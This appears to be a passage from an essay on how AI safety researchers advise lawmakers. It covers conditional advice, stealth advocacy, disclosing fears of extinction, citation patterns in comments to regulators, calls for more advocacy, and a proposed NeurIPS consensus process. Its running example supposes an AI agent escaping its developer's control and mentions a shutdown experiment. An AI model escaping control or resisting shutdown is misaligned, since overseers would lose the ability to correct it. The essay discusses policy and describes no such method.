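She can also give conditional advice, which links her findings to a policy without choosing anyone's values. Suppose she and her colleagues put the chance that this agent escapes its developer's control within a year between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. If the senators would accept a risk of up to 1 in 20, they can allow the release. If they would accept at most 1 in 100,000, they should hold the agent back. If their limit is 1 in 1,000, they can't tell from the evidence whether the agent meets it, and they have to decide who bears the burden of proof.

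Conditional advice can still steer people. If she mentioned only the limit of 1 in 100,000, the senators would hear only a reason to hold the agent back. She should include at least one limit that leads to the policy she likes least.

If she wants the bill to pass, she can openly argue for it. She might tell the committee that she would rather make people wait three months for a useful product than accept a risk nobody can measure well. She might add that someone who cares more about early access could accept all her results and still vote no. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, whom Alvarez quotes, warns that if scientists don't explain their values, "people will choose for them what values they hold." Tamsin Edwards, another climate scientist, doubts that explaining helps much, because audiences routinely ignore a scientist's warning that she is only giving her opinion. The researcher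 could at least put her findings and her recommendation in separate documents.

She would become a stealth advocate if she told the committee, "My results show that this agent is not safe to release." Her results show what the agent did in her trials, and calling it unsafe applies a limit that she chose herself and did not disclose. She could also mislead the senators with true statements, by leaving out the trials with the extra instruction or by describing four options that are all restrictions. A company scientist is a stealth advocate for the other side if they testify that there is "no evidence of harm" without mentioning that nobody has looked for any.

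### Hiding the larger fear

A researcher may also give a respectable reason for a policy and keep her real one to herself. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to stop the race to superintelligence, objects to this in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He describes a dinner where he urged the guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest fear anyone raised was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a bigger worry, and that the process could start within three years.

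Soares thinks a modest request looks "fishy" when it comes from people who privately expect everyone to die. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, to be much more explicit about extinction. A friend who helped write the bill concluded from the veto that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares admits that the outcome fits both views. As newer evidence for being explicit, he cites the warm praise that national security experts and other prominent people gave his book on AI and extinction, though most of the elected officials and AI workers he approached declined to comment.

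Soares's advice is sound for a witness who may face questions, because a senator who later discovers her real reason will wonder what else she left out. The advice doesn't require her to treat her fears as obvious. Soares suggests telling a senator that he doesn't have to agree, offering to explain the reasons, and working together where their interests overlap. She also doesn't have to begin every conversation with extinction. If she honestly supports DNA screening because it would stop terrorists, she can leave superintelligence out of that conversation, provided she answers truthfully when someone asks about it.

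### What advisers put in writing

Few researchers testify, but anyone can write to a federal agency. Before an American agency makes a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for Pielke's roles in such comments. They collected responses to 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, issued by ten agencies. They dropped attachments of less than two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments.

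A language model then extracted the sources each comment cited. About four in five of the citations it extracted were correct when Tran and colleagues checked them against comments they had labelled by hand. They sorted the sources by type and compared commenters, adjusting for the length of each comment. In the table, businesses are set at 1, so a 2 means twice as many citations as businesses. Figures marked with an asterisk could be due to chance.

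| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2* |

Tran and colleagues conclude that civil society organisations act as honest brokers, because they cite many kinds of source. They think universities and government bodies are closer to science arbiters, since these concentrate on the kind of evidence they produce themselves. They class businesses, which cite less and rely mostly on websites, as issue advocates.

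Citations are only indirect evidence of these roles. A commenter could cite 60 papers in support of a ban, or describe four policies fairly without citing anything. Tran and colleagues didn't record which policies each comment supported or how it used its sources. They describe civil society groups as drawing on "whatever sources support their position", as an advocate would. Their findings are better evidence that companies don't overwhelm regulators with research in these comments, though companies can still influence regulators through lobbying and the press.

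Tran and colleagues also counted how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study did so at least once, but 38 of them made 55 per cent of the self-citations. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. Tran and colleagues suggest that the roles may belong to particular organisations more than to whole sectors. This is plausible, but self-citation is a poor guide to advocacy, because the researcher with the shutdown experiment would have to cite herself if nobody else had run one.

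A better study would have people read a sample of the comments and record how many policies each comment describes and whether it mentions any evidence against the policy it supports.

Even well-supported comments may not change much. A study of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came without any change to the binding text.

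### Urgency and the case for advocacy

Some researchers think the danger is too close to leave time for careful memos. The climate scientist Michael Mann argued in 2014, as Alvarez recounts, that global warming was so urgent that scientists could no longer stay on the sidelines. Urgency can justify arguing for an imperfect policy before a committee has compared all the alternatives, but it doesn't justify disguising that advocacy as science. The urgency of the AI problem is also one of the facts in dispute, so an advocate who insists that there is no time to debate it has assumed that her side is right.

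Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, wants the field to move effort from research to advocacy. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does advocacy, and tells readers to discount his views accordingly. He argues that governments already know of cheap measures, such as screening DNA orders, but haven't made them compulsory, so another good paper adds little. By one count he cites, 84 of the 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with industry and 12 were with civil society. By another estimate, American AI governance has about 200 researchers and 56 advocates. Segerie wants at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many.

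Segerie is surely right that a good measure nobody has heard of won't become law. But he assumes that most powerful officials are unworried mainly because nobody has talked seriously with them about catastrophic risk, though he acknowledges that some have had that conversation and dismissed the danger. If an official weighs AI's benefits differently, or distrusts American AI companies, more meetings may only make the disagreement clearer. Segerie cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. He takes this as a reason to repeat the message, but it could equally be a reason to expect little from repeating it.

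One of Segerie's figures shows how easily a campaigner can overstate a case. He searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that only one contained the word "takeover". A reader used an AI model to check what the submissions meant and found 108 that raised loss of control or similar dangers. Segerie added the correction, but pointed out that only about ten of the 108 discussed extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

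Another problem with his proposal to judge this work by "minds moved" is that it would reward someone who persuaded a minister of something false. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* raises the separate worry that some people have turned away from technical work because they think it hopeless, even though people have often badly underestimated how quickly scientific knowledge would grow. Segerie doesn't want research to stop, and he asks for studies that could prove him wrong.

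### Should company employees speak out?

*Safety researchers should take a public stance* (Bagiński and Buteau, 2025) addresses people who work at AI companies but would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. It argues that these employees should say publicly that it would be better for everyone to stop than to continue the present race, even if they keep their jobs. Each employee may support a ban but think hardly anyone else does. Politicians may take the silence of safety staff as a sign that the companies have the danger under control. If enough employees spoke, a ban could become easier to negotiate.

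This argument works only if there are many silent supporters. Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that he would be shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of employees at AI companies spoke up, because many sincerely disagree. He also thinks that a ban is politically unrealistic and that a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy the managers whom safety researchers need to persuade. He thinks researchers can do more good by getting their company to use safer methods.

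Nanda's case depends on influence that outsiders can't see or check. He concedes that people who watch him on a podcast may draw wrong conclusions if they think he is speaking freely. Soares answered that a safety researcher who can't say he would prefer a halt helps make the race look responsible. Soares thinks even a dozen respected people at one company could change what their colleagues feel able to say.

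Bagiński and Buteau also want the AI safety community to praise employees who speak out and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join a company and stay silent. A reader objected that this would pressure people to make extreme statements. Bagiński and Buteau's side has reason to worry about that, because a politician learns very little from a statement an employee made to keep her friends.

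Another reader thought experts should say clearly that there is a catastrophic risk, without calling on governments to pause AI. This would keep them close to the arbiter's role. One of the two authors replied that politicians could hear such a warning as a request for research money, and that some ask whether experts support stopping. An employee can answer by giving her estimate of the risk as an expert and her view of a pause as a citizen. She may also think it is too early to call for a pause. One researcher who signed the 2023 letter calling for one now thinks it was premature, and fears that early calls use up political will that people may need later.

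### A consensus of researchers

Individual researchers' statements, however honest, don't show a government what the field as a whole believes. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani (2025) argues that the field's leading conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, should find out. Bommasani, whose call for strong evidence before drastic policy Casper and colleagues had criticised, distinguishes gathering evidence from forming a consensus about it. The International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts, already gathers evidence, but when he wrote he knew of no established process for forming a consensus. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI, though its role was still unclear to him.

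Bommasani proposes a standing working group and public debates, with surveys of researchers before and after the debates. The group's members would try to reach agreement by discussion, as IPCC authors do, and would report their uncertainty where they could not. They might begin with which tests of AI models are trustworthy. European law requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to use tests that reflect "the state of the art", so it would help if researchers agreed on what that is. Bommasani would leave out whether governments should regulate AI now, and he accepts that how much testing to demand is not a purely scientific question.

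This suits the factual part of a mixed dispute, since a senator can trust a test more if both sceptics and worried researchers accept it. It is less suited to the question of catastrophe. Bommasani admits that the search for consensus may have led the IPCC to leave out or play down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A report limited to what those experts agree on could be accurate and still leave a legislature thinking the danger was small.

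The working group could reduce this problem by publishing the full spread of its members' estimates, with the reasons behind the highest and lowest. It would also have to address conflicts of interest, because NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for funding. Bommasani thinks rules can manage these conflicts. The rules would need to be strict if members were judging tests that their own employers must pass.

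### Giving the roles to different people

One person can't easily be an arbiter, a broker and an advocate at the same hearing. Segerie suggests that a mature field has some people who work inside institutions and others who campaign outside them. Buteau is a campaigner for ControlAI. Working alone in Canada, he got members of parliament from several parties to sign a statement on the danger of superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed. An evaluator whom both sides need to trust would take a bigger risk by doing the same, particularly if she supported a candidate. *Nature* lost a lot of trust when it did that.

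The evaluators, the committee and the campaign have to be separate in practice, though. If one foundation funds all three, a sceptical senator may reasonably treat them as one organisation. They should disclose the shared funding, and the committee should include people who don't depend on it. A researcher who moves from testing AI to campaigning should announce the change so that nobody mistakes her opinions for test results.

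Company employees also may not control what they publish. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee recalls that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that most of their comments concerned appearances, not rigour. An employee who testifies to a Senate committee about her company's model should therefore say who reviewed her statement and whether anyone asked her to remove a result. If she isn't free to answer, the committee should also call an outside researcher who has had access to the model.
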